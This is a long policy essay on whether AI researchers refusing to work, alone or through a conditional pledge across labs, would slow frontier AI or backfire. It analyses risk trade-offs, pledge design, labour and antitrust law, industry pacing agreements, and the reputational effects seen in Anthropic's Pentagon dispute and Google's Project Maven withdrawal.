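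### Putting the costs and benefits together

A refusal lowers total risk if

*v* × *m* > *f* × *g* + *C*

where *v* is the risk removed by each month of delay, *m* is the number of months, *f* is the fall in the chance that the careful lab is first, and *g* is the difference in risk between the labs. As before, *C* is the average rise in risk from a less cautious workforce. The left side is the benefit of delay, and *f* × *g* is the cost of the careful lab losing ground.

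Suppose a refusal delays the frontier by two months and lowers the careful lab's chance of being first from 70% to 55%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when the careful lab is first and 20% when its rival is, this change raises the overall risk by 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the refusal also raises the risk at the careful lab by one point, because its remaining staff are less cautious, and leaves the risk at the rival unchanged. The careful lab is first 55% of the time, so this adds 0.55 points on average. The total increase is 2.05 points, so the delay must reduce the risk by just over one point per month to make the refusal worthwhile.

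The answer changes a good deal with the difference between the labs. The other numbers in this table stay the same.

| Risk if the careful lab is first | Risk if the rival is first | Cost of lost ground | Cost of less cautious staff | Each month of delay must remove more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3.0 points | 0.55 points | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 20% | 1.5 points | 0.55 points | 1.0 points |
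| 10% | 15% | 0.75 points | 0.55 points | 0.65 points |
| 13% | 13% | 0 | 0.55 points | 0.28 points |

If the labs are equally risky, it doesn't matter which one is ahead, and the only remaining harm from refusal is that less cautious staff do the work. If those who refuse stay at their labs and keep their influence, that harm may be close to zero, in which case almost any useful delay is worth having.

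Nobody has a good estimate of how much a month of delay would reduce risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to improve alignment. Suppose that "greatly" means by half. In the second row of the table, total risk starts at 13%, so halving it over a year would remove about 0.54 points a month, and halving it over two years about 0.27. Both are well short of the one point required, so the refusal would backfire. In the last row, total risk also starts at 13%, but the requirement is only 0.28 points, so the faster rate is nearly double what is needed and the slower one is slightly too low.

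At the faster rate, the refusal lowers total risk as long as the two labs' risks differ by less than about 3.6 points. If the remaining staff are no less cautious than before, the limit rises to about 7 points. The Safety Index doesn't measure risk in points, but Anthropic's small lead over OpenAI in it makes a gap that small plausible between those two companies. A gap that small is less plausible between Anthropic and xAI.

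The value of a month also depends on what people do with it. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are far more informative, so a month of study is probably worth more now. But Amodei had in mind a coordinated slowdown, in which labs use the time for safety. After a refusal, a lab that had lost a tenth of its researchers might spend the month rushing to catch up, and cut its testing to do so. Its risk would then rise by more than the one point in the example, even if its remaining staff were as cautious as before. The delay would be worth more if the people who refused spent the month on safety research that every lab could use.

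## Can refusal be coordinated across labs?

A refusal slows a careful lab relative to its rivals only if that lab loses more labour than they do. Supporters of refusal can therefore reply that researchers at every lab should stop together, to delay dangerous AI without letting any lab gain on another.

A researcher at Anthropic who stops work first, hoping that people at xAI will follow, may wait a long time. A conditional pledge avoids this by binding nobody until enough people have signed, so its effect depends heavily on what counts as enough.

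### How a conditional pledge works

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. People promise to contribute to something that would benefit them all, and the promises take effect only if enough people make them. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, backers pay nothing unless a project's pledges reach its target.

Suppose that a researcher who refuses would lose *c* in pay and career prospects, that a refusal by enough people is worth *B* to that researcher, and that the refusal takes effect once 500 people sign.

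| Other people who sign | Result if the researcher doesn't sign | Result if the researcher signs |
|---|---|---|
| 498 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 499 | 0 | *B* − *c* |
| 500 or more | *B* | *B* − *c* |

The first row shows why the pledge is attractive. Someone who stopped work with too few others would lose *c* and achieve nothing, but they would lose nothing by signing a pledge that failed, at least if the names stayed secret. The last row shows the pledge's weakness. Once 500 others have signed, a researcher who doesn't sign gets the benefit without giving anything up. If there is a 1% chance that exactly 499 others sign and a 20% chance that more do, signing is worthwhile only if *B* is more than 21 times *c*.

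Someone who thinks the refusal might prevent a catastrophe could easily value it that highly. The table also slightly understates the case for signing, because each extra refuser slows the lab a little more. A higher threshold makes it harder to leave the signing to others, but makes the pledge more likely to fail.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign, the organiser pays a bonus to those who did, so people have a reason to sign even when they expect the pledge to fail. This would probably work badly for AI researchers, because a $1,000 bonus would mean little at their salaries, and a much larger one would attract signers who had no intention of stopping work.

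### The proposal of May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposed a pledge of this kind. Once at least N employees at each frontier lab had signed, every signer would stop work on "AI model advancement" for at least K months. The author did not specify either number. The labs were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

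Signers could stop their usual work by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and working only on safety projects. They would return to their old work after K months unless the lab had dismissed or replaced them, so the composition effect should be smaller than after a wave of resignations.

The author wanted to start by surveying lab employees about whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. Because the questions could put people's jobs at risk, the author thought the survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or research institute as a partner. If enough people were interested, a secure website would collect pledges from staff who gave their real names and proved where they worked. Until the pledge took effect, the site would keep the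 names secret and show only how many people had signed at each lab, with letters in place of the labs' names, so that signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and prepare.

The author hoped that the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. Signing it would be stronger evidence of alarm than signing an open letter, because the signers would be offering to give something up. The author thought that if hardly anyone signed, that would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. But a government might just as easily conclude that the people who know AI best aren't very worried. The author fears that the public already thinks this because researchers keep working.

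The model for the proposal was a moratorium on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Biologists who had pioneered the research agreed to stop because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. That promise was easier to make than a similar one by AI researchers would be, because a living mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and no large company depended on making one.

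### What the threshold counts

The signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier* gives a rough idea of how different thresholds would work. This table shows who would stop if everyone in akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list had signed a pledge instead. A real pledge would attract far fewer signatures, and perhaps in different proportions.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
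| At least 1,000 signers in total | 533 | 330 | 191 | 62 |
| At least 100 at each of the four labs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 50 at each of the four labs | 533 | 330 | 191 | 62 |

If the pledge takes effect at a total of 1,000 signers, almost half of the people who stop work are at Anthropic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 1,054 signers between them, so the pledge would take effect even if nobody at Meta had signed. This is the uneven refusal that the backfire argument predicts, and a condition on the total number of signers does not prevent it.

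A minimum at each lab, as in the May proposal, gives more protection. But a minimum of 100 is not met because Meta is 38 signatures short, so more than 1,000 people elsewhere keep working. A minimum of 50 is met, and the same people stop as under the total threshold of 1,000. Either kind of threshold determines only whether the refusal begins. Once it does, 533 people stop at one lab and 62 at Meta.

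A minimum for each lab would still change how organisers behave. If the trigger were only a total number of signatures, they could collect them wherever that was easiest, probably at the careful labs. With a minimum of 50 per lab, signatures at Anthropic beyond the first 50 would not bring the trigger any closer, so organisers would have to spend their time recruiting staff at Meta.

They would also have to win over xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Only 18 people on the first-day list worked outside the four labs in the table, so a pledge covering all seven labs would fail at any minimum above 18. It would probably fail at a much lower minimum, since hardly anyone from xAI signed the letter.

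### Limiting how many people stop

A pledge could prevent an uneven refusal by capping the share of staff who stop work at each lab. One rule would set the cap at the share of staff who signed at the lab with the lowest share of signers. Based on the first-day counts and the LinkedIn staff numbers used earlier, Google DeepMind has the lowest share of the three labs with known staff numbers, at 1.9%. A looser rule would set the cap at twice the lowest share.

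With *b* at 0.5, and assuming that researchers signed at the same rate as other staff, a year-long refusal would have these effects:

| Rule | People who stop at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Anthropic loses | OpenAI loses | Google loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 533, 330, 191 | 18 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| Up to the lowest share | 104, 196, 191 | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Up to twice the lowest share | 208, 330, 191 | 7 days | 6 days | 3 days |

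The strict limit preserves Anthropic's position but eliminates most of the delay. If Anthropic is ahead by a month, the frontier moves back by three days instead of 18. Under the looser limit, the frontier moves back by seven days, and Anthropic loses only about a day to OpenAI and less than four days to Google.

Under a limit, some people who want to stop would have to keep working, but signers could take turns stopping. If 104 of Anthropic's 533 signers were out at any one time, each would stop for only about ten weeks of the year. More people might sign on those terms. But the lab would have to hand over projects all year, which might disrupt it more than losing the same 104 people for the whole year.

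The May proposal would count any employee towards a lab's minimum, so a recruiter's pledge would help the lab reach it without taking any labour away from its next model. A lab could appear to match Anthropic's refusal with 100 people from its sales department. Organisers would do better to count only people who do capabilities work, and perhaps to count each leading researcher several times, but they would need to know a lot about each signer's job.

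Both limits give the least willing lab a veto. If nobody at xAI signs, the lowest share is zero, so both limits are zero. Executives at any one lab could therefore prevent an industry-wide stoppage by keeping their own staff from signing. The Chinese government could do the same at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Organisers could reduce this problem by leaving out labs too far behind to overtake the others during the refusal. If a fifth of researchers at each leading lab stopped for six months, each lab would lose about 0.6 months with *b* at 0.5. A lab several months behind, as xAI apparently was in May, would still be behind at the end. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may both be within a month or so of Anthropic, so they would have to take part. But the more people refuse, the more labs organisers must include. If everyone at the three leading labs stopped for six months, a rival five months behind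 would take the lead.

### Proving who has signed

Organisers have to check that signers work at the labs without letting the labs identify them. The obvious method is to send a code to a work email address, but the employer runs the mail server and could see the message. According to the May proposal, which offers no real solution, there is probably no way to verify a work address with zero risk.

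Cryptography offers a partial solution. Mail servers digitally sign the messages they send, and some tools let a person prove they hold a message from a particular company without revealing their name. A researcher could use an old email, so nothing new would have to pass through the lab's systems. Organisers would still need the names once the pledge took effect. They could encrypt the names and divide the key among several trustees, who would combine their parts only after the last lab had reached its threshold.

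*Pacing the Frontier* evidently used a method that satisfied 267 anonymous signatories. But two of the companies endorsed that letter, so a leak would have done most of its signatories little harm. A leak would be much more dangerous for people on a list of those who planned to stop work.

Replacing the labs' names with letters wouldn't hide much either. If one organisation had 533 signers, most readers would guess it was Anthropic. Showing only whether each lab had reached its minimum would reveal less, but signers would then have little warning before the pledge took effect.

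### Broken promises

A pledge can also fail because people sign it and then keep working. Some might never have meant to stop. For example, an executive at a less careful lab could have a few dozen loyal employees sign, then keep them working after the pledge took effect and researchers elsewhere walked out. Others might sign sincerely and lose their nerve. With a minimum of 50, only 13 broken promises at Meta would bring the number there below the threshold, compared with 484 at Anthropic.

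The Free State Project suggests how many people might break a pledge to act together. It asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed, which happened in 2016. The signers were supposed to move within five years, but by 2022 only about 6,000 had done so. If people at the labs kept their word at the same rate, about 19 of Meta's 62 signers would follow through. Stopping work for a few months is easier than moving house, but people are more likely to lose their jobs over it.

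Broken promises would probably make the refusal more uneven across labs as well as smaller, because researchers seem unlikely to break them at the same rate everywhere. A researcher whose chief executive mocks talk of doom has more to fear from refusing than one whose chief executive signed the letter.

Organisers could add a second stage in which signers confirm the pledge under their own names, and nobody stops work until enough people at every lab have done so. They could also require signers to renew the pledge each month, so that everyone would return to work if the number of signers at one lab collapsed. This would limit how much a careful lab could lose to cheating. But signers would have to identify themselves to their employers while the refusal might still fall through, which keeping names secret was meant to prevent.

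Even honest signers will change jobs. Under the May proposal, signers could withdraw, and would be expected to if they left the lab where they had signed. Senior researchers often move between these companies, so somebody would have to keep checking where signers work.

### Dismissal and visas

The researchers who signed would risk losing their jobs, and some would also risk losing the right to stay in the country. The May proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Some of these people are now citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs.

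Under American immigration rules, H-1B workers can strike without violating the terms of their visas, but being dismissed starts a 60-day grace period. If the refusal lasted three months or more, a worker dismissed on the first day would have to find a new sponsor before it ended. The employers most eager to hire that worker would often be other frontier labs, which would want them to do the work they had promised not to do. A lab with many staff on visas might therefore see fewer people refuse than a lab whose staff were equally worried but mostly American.

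Researchers in China face more serious risks. According to the proposal, they may come under greater government scrutiny and suffer consequences beyond losing their jobs. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. The proposal also raises the question of whether a pledge without the Chinese labs would still be worthwhile, and whether Western researchers would sign it. Because the Chinese labs are 6 to 12 months behind, a short refusal probably wouldn't let them take the lead, but some signers might not want to help them catch up at all.

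### What American labour law protects

American law gives most private-sector employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists fired for walking out of a freezing workshop. In 1978 it held that this right also covers employees who support workers at other companies. Researchers therefore wouldn't lose protection just for coordinating with people at rival labs.

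Their reason for stopping is a bigger problem. The law covers disputes about pay, hours and conditions, but generally not protests about what a company's products do to other people. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, decided that nursing home staff who had reported excessive heat weren't protected, because they had acted for the residents and not for themselves. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is also trying to protect themselves, but they would be in just as much danger if they worked somewhere else.

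A separate provision covers people who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions at their place of employment. Courts want objective evidence of the danger, and a future catastrophe would be hard to describe as a condition at the researchers' workplace. Researchers could try this argument after an incident in which a lab lost control of a model, but relying on it would be a considerable risk.

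Researchers would have a better chance if they asked for something that looks like a term of employment, such as the right to turn down capabilities projects without punishment. The union at Google DeepMind wants something close to this, and a strike for it could in principle spread to several labs. The researchers' reasons for wanting it would matter less, because the dispute would be about their own duties at work.

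Even a protected strike offers limited security. An employer can't fire people for joining one, but in a strike over pay or conditions it can hire permanent replacements, and the strikers then have to wait for vacancies. The law also excludes supervisors and managers, so it probably wouldn't protect many of the senior researchers whose absence would slow a lab most, because they direct other people's work. The protection also generally doesn't cover the easiest form of refusal in the May proposal, which is coming to work and doing only safety projects.

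British law would make a joint refusal harder still. A lawful strike requires a ballot and a dispute between workers and their own employer, and since 1990 strikes in support of another company's staff have had almost no protection. Google DeepMind's London researchers couldn't safely walk out when a pledge took effect in California unless they also had their own dispute with their employer at the time.

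### Agreements between the companies

The companies could avoid an uneven slowdown by agreeing to slow down together. Their researchers would have nothing to refuse, cautious people would keep their jobs and influence, and every lab that joined would accept the same limits. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan for this. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

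Rivals can't see what happens inside a lab, so a company that promised to slow down could break its word without anyone noticing. A pledge among researchers wouldn't solve this problem, but the evaluators would. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and calls their presence the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

The heads of the other leading labs welcomed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators and agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Musk's support is interesting because so few xAI employees had signed the July letter. An agreement between companies needs one chief executive's consent at each lab, so it could include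 a lab where a staff pledge would have no chance.

But Musk's post didn't commit xAI to anything, and Google DeepMind has since said it sees no need for an unconditional pause. Meta's leadership wasn't among those who publicly agreed.

Axios reports that OpenAI's Altman had already discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials in July. In September he said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, and at the end of November the company called for shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence. These proposals are close enough to Amodei's that the two companies could probably agree on a common rule, but they would still need Google, at least, to accept it.

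The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and on September 29 he published an accord on AI safety practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They include all five American labs in the May proposal.

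### Fourteen days or ninety

In November Amodei went further and set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable, and writes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

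The speed limit shows how much more a company will accept if its rivals must too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic has chosen for itself.

The AI safety writer Olle Häggström thought 14 days absurdly short. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

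Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that once AI was improving itself, it would need six more generations of Claude to become dangerously capable. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, within the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because research would continue with older models during each wait. Even so, the longer wait could make a substantial difference if every lab observed it, but most of that difference depends on a law or agreement that doesn't yet exist.

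### The antitrust dispute

Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking the law. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business.

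The plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. They argue that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers across the country.

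The case rests almost entirely on the companies' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They also point out that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

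The companies can say they agreed only that slowing down would be wise. None of the public statements set a speed or a date, and the one promise Altman clearly matched was about access for evaluators. A detailed agreement on pace would be easier to challenge under antitrust law, and a safety motive might not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

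In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without one. If they are right, the companies could share safety methods and let evaluators in while leaving any limits on speed to governments. An American waiver would also have limited reach. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and its only safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

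The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, though the labs say competition prevents this. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. This route would bind every American lab equally, but it needs a government willing to act.

Researchers have more legal freedom to coordinate across labs than their employers do. American antitrust law largely exempts employees who act together in a labour dispute, but they can lose the exemption if they combine with businesses to restrain trade. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined local manufacturers and contractors in keeping out competitors' equipment. A pledge that researchers organised alone would therefore be legally safer than one their chief executives helped to write.

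That distinction may matter because the plaintiffs already cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination, since senior staff at several labs signed it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman has also said that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording.

### Pressing for a joint slowdown

Researchers could keep working and push their companies to accept common limits. The July letter was an attempt at this, and it did not put the careful labs at a disadvantage. Less than seven weeks later, the heads of four competing labs had spoken in favour of pacing. The letter may have helped, but Amodei gave two other reasons for the September plan, the sudden acceleration of AI progress and the hacking of Hugging Face. If OpenAI helped with the wording, the letter partly expressed what the company's management already wanted.

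Researchers could back this demand with a pledge to stop work only if their own company rejected limits that its main rivals were ready to accept. The company could then end the stoppage by accepting the limits. Only a lab that held out would face a stoppage, so a careful lab that had agreed to slow down would lose nobody.

The researchers could avoid the antitrust problem by asking each company to support a law with a 60-day or 90-day wait, because competitors can legally lobby together for legislation. The strike would probably have no legal protection, since it would concern government policy more than working conditions. Researchers would have to count on being hard to replace to keep their jobs.

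This kind of threat would be weakest at xAI and not much stronger at Meta. It would be more credible at Google, whose London staff have already discussed a research strike.

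## Do firms that carry on pay for it in reputation?

Supporters of refusal also expect a lab that carries on while others stop to damage its reputation. Researchers may avoid working there, customers may leave and politicians may turn against it. This reply succeeds only if these losses slow the lab by about as much as the refusal slows its more careful rivals.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. It differs from a collective refusal because the company rather than its staff refused, and it refused only to let a customer use its models for certain purposes. Anthropic kept making Claude more capable throughout the dispute.

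### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later disagreed over how the military could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for anything lawful. In February the Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which Lovely says the government had only ever done to companies tied to American adversaries. Anthropic still refused, and it lost the contract on February 27.

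OpenAI announced its own deal within about a day, and Google followed later. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Curry (2026) reports in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, accepted "any lawful use".

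Employees at Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the leaders of both companies to jointly refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March 10, and Lovely later counted nearly 1,000 at Google and over 100 at OpenAI. The letter didn't commit anyone to stop work if the appeal failed. More than 600 Google employees later signed another letter against classified work, but Google went ahead with the work.

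Some OpenAI researchers criticised the deal in public. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, called its restrictions "window dressing", according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware, is the clearest case of someone leaving over the deal. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes Kalinowski citing "principle" as the reason. Others may have left quietly for the same reason, but losing one hardware specialist would hardly delay OpenAI's next model.

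The criticism changed the deal. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that within days Sam Altman admitted OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. So criticism can push a company that carries on to accept some of the limits its rival wanted. But OpenAI kept the contract, and "any lawful use" was still the standard term when other companies signed in May.

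### Customers

The public reacted quickly. On Saturday, February 28, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached first place in US app downloads that day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

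ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, however, so Claude could gain many users while ChatGPT lost only a small share of its own. By Monday, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide were rising again. Later figures come from the market-research firm Apptopia and from Epoch AI. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) briefs give each app's share of the American market in May and compare daily users in June with those at the start of the year. Epoch AI asked American adults in March and April which AI services they had used in the past week.

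| Measure (United States) | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls of ChatGPT | Up 295% on February 28 | Three times the previous month's average from February 28 to March 3 |
| Daily users of the ChatGPT app | Down 13% on February 28 and 5% on March 1 | 12% below the start of the year in the June brief |
| ChatGPT's share of the app market | 45.3% in January | 38.1% in April |
| Claude's share of the app market | 1.5% in January | 13.1% in April, about 17% in the June brief |
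| Adults who had used Claude in the past week | 3.0% in early March | 4.4% in mid-March, 4.3% in early April |

Claude's gain clearly lasted for months, though its size is uncertain. The market shares imply that Claude's audience was about a third the size of ChatGPT's in April. Apptopia also reports how many people use both apps, and those figures imply that Claude's audience was only about a twentieth the size of ChatGPT's in May. Perhaps one set counts daily users and the other counts everyone who opened the app during the month.

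It is much less clear that ChatGPT lost users because of the deal. Alberto points out in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT's share of the American app market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January, or about 2.0 points a month. From January to April it fell by 2.4 points a month. If the old trend had continued, its share at the end of April would have been only about one point higher.

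Many people seem to have added Claude while continuing to use ChatGPT. The proportion of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, so Apptopia concluded that Claude wasn't taking ChatGPT's customers.

Claude was also climbing before the dispute peaked. By Lee's figures, it ranked 124th on Apple's American chart on January 28 and apparently in the twenties by February 22. Fast Company (2026) partly credited a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT. Epoch AI's survey didn't ask people why they used Claude, and the rise it found is only just statistically significant.

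*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed. That is reasonable, but the reply to the backfire argument works only if rivals lose, and a company can gain from its own principled stand without its rivals losing much.

Alberto estimated how much a boycott could hurt OpenAI. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that began in January, claimed 2.5 million signatures, while ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. If 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. Even if OpenAI cut its computing power by 0.4%, its research would slow by a day or two a year.

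People who leave over a military contract may be more likely than average to pay for ChatGPT, which would raise that figure. Investors might also react more strongly than customers. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, warned before the dispute that ChatGPT's falling share could complicate OpenAI's plans to go public. But the loss would have to be dozens of times larger to delay OpenAI's progress by a month or two.

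Claude's good reputation hadn't spread to most people who didn't use it, either. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted services. The equivalent figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Google's Gemini, whose makers had both signed with the Pentagon. Among Claude users, the figure was 76%. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, though some users presumably chose it because they already trusted it.

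A staff refusal would probably help a careful lab's sales less than this dispute did. Customers who moved to Claude in March got a product at least comparable to their old one, from a company taking a stand. If a fifth of Anthropic's researchers walked out because they thought the work might kill everyone, its next model would arrive later, and headlines would focus on the danger of its own products. Customers might then avoid the lab whose researchers had refused.

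### Political goodwill

The Pentagon penalized Anthropic, the company that refused. Its "supply chain risk" label stopped military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and for a time risked driving away other customers too. In March a judge in California blocked most of the measures, which eased fears that Anthropic would become "an industry pariah", according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. In August the same court ruled that the label had been "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

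But the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld its use of the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The contract was worth about 1% of what Anthropic was earning in a year by early March. Trouble with the government could cost much more. In June the administration put export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, over their ability to find weaknesses in software, and the company had to disable both models for all users. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, noted that OpenAI was offering a model with similar uses at the time and faced no controls. Kahn suggested that Anthropic had consulted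 officials badly, that the administration was punishing it for political reasons, or both. Anthropic has since been able to sell its models again.

Anthropic's capabilities gave it some protection. Lovely wrote in May that Mythos had made the government more dependent on the company than ever, and that both sides reportedly wanted to end their dispute. A lab whose researchers had stopped improving its models would have had less to bargain with.

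OpenAI still had support in the administration. A White House official told Curi it was an incredible partner, although another source complained about the influence of its researchers. Political criticism of the companies that signed came mainly from people with less power over them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained in July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about what its contracts ruled out.

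A different government might reward caution. If voters or legislators wanted AI to slow down, a lab that ignored a large refusal could face hearings, lost contracts and hostile laws. But such a government could regulate every lab directly, so the researchers' refusal would matter mostly as a way to persuade it to act.

### Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven can be judged over a longer period, because its employees protested eight years ago. Maven used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire in 2019, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, took over the work.

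Giving up the contract cost Google little at the time. According to emails leaked in 2018, the work was worth about $15 million at first and might grow to $250 million a year, which would have been under 0.2% of Google's 2018 revenue. But the company lost some goodwill in Washington. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, called in 2019 for the FBI and CIA to investigate Google and complained that it worked in China but not with the Pentagon. Nobody seems to have measured whether Google recruited or kept more researchers because it withdrew.

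The work became very valuable to Palantir. In 2024 the US Army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Palantir did have reputational trouble in those years. In 2019 more than 1,000 students pledged not to work there because of its contracts with the US immigration authorities. The company continued to grow, perhaps because it could hire people who did not object to such work.

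Maven may have developed more slowly without Google's engineers, but it continued and later became the system through which the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks. Google, which had withdrawn from Maven, was again doing classified military work by 2026.

### Do researchers choose careful employers?

Reputation should matter most in recruitment, since frontier labs compete for a small number of people who can be choosy. An OpenAI investor told Curi in October that labs had to prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. The investor has money at stake in whether that is true and no obvious reason to flatter researchers, but this is one anonymous remark without figures, made in a month when OpenAI's staff were openly quarrelling with the company over safety.

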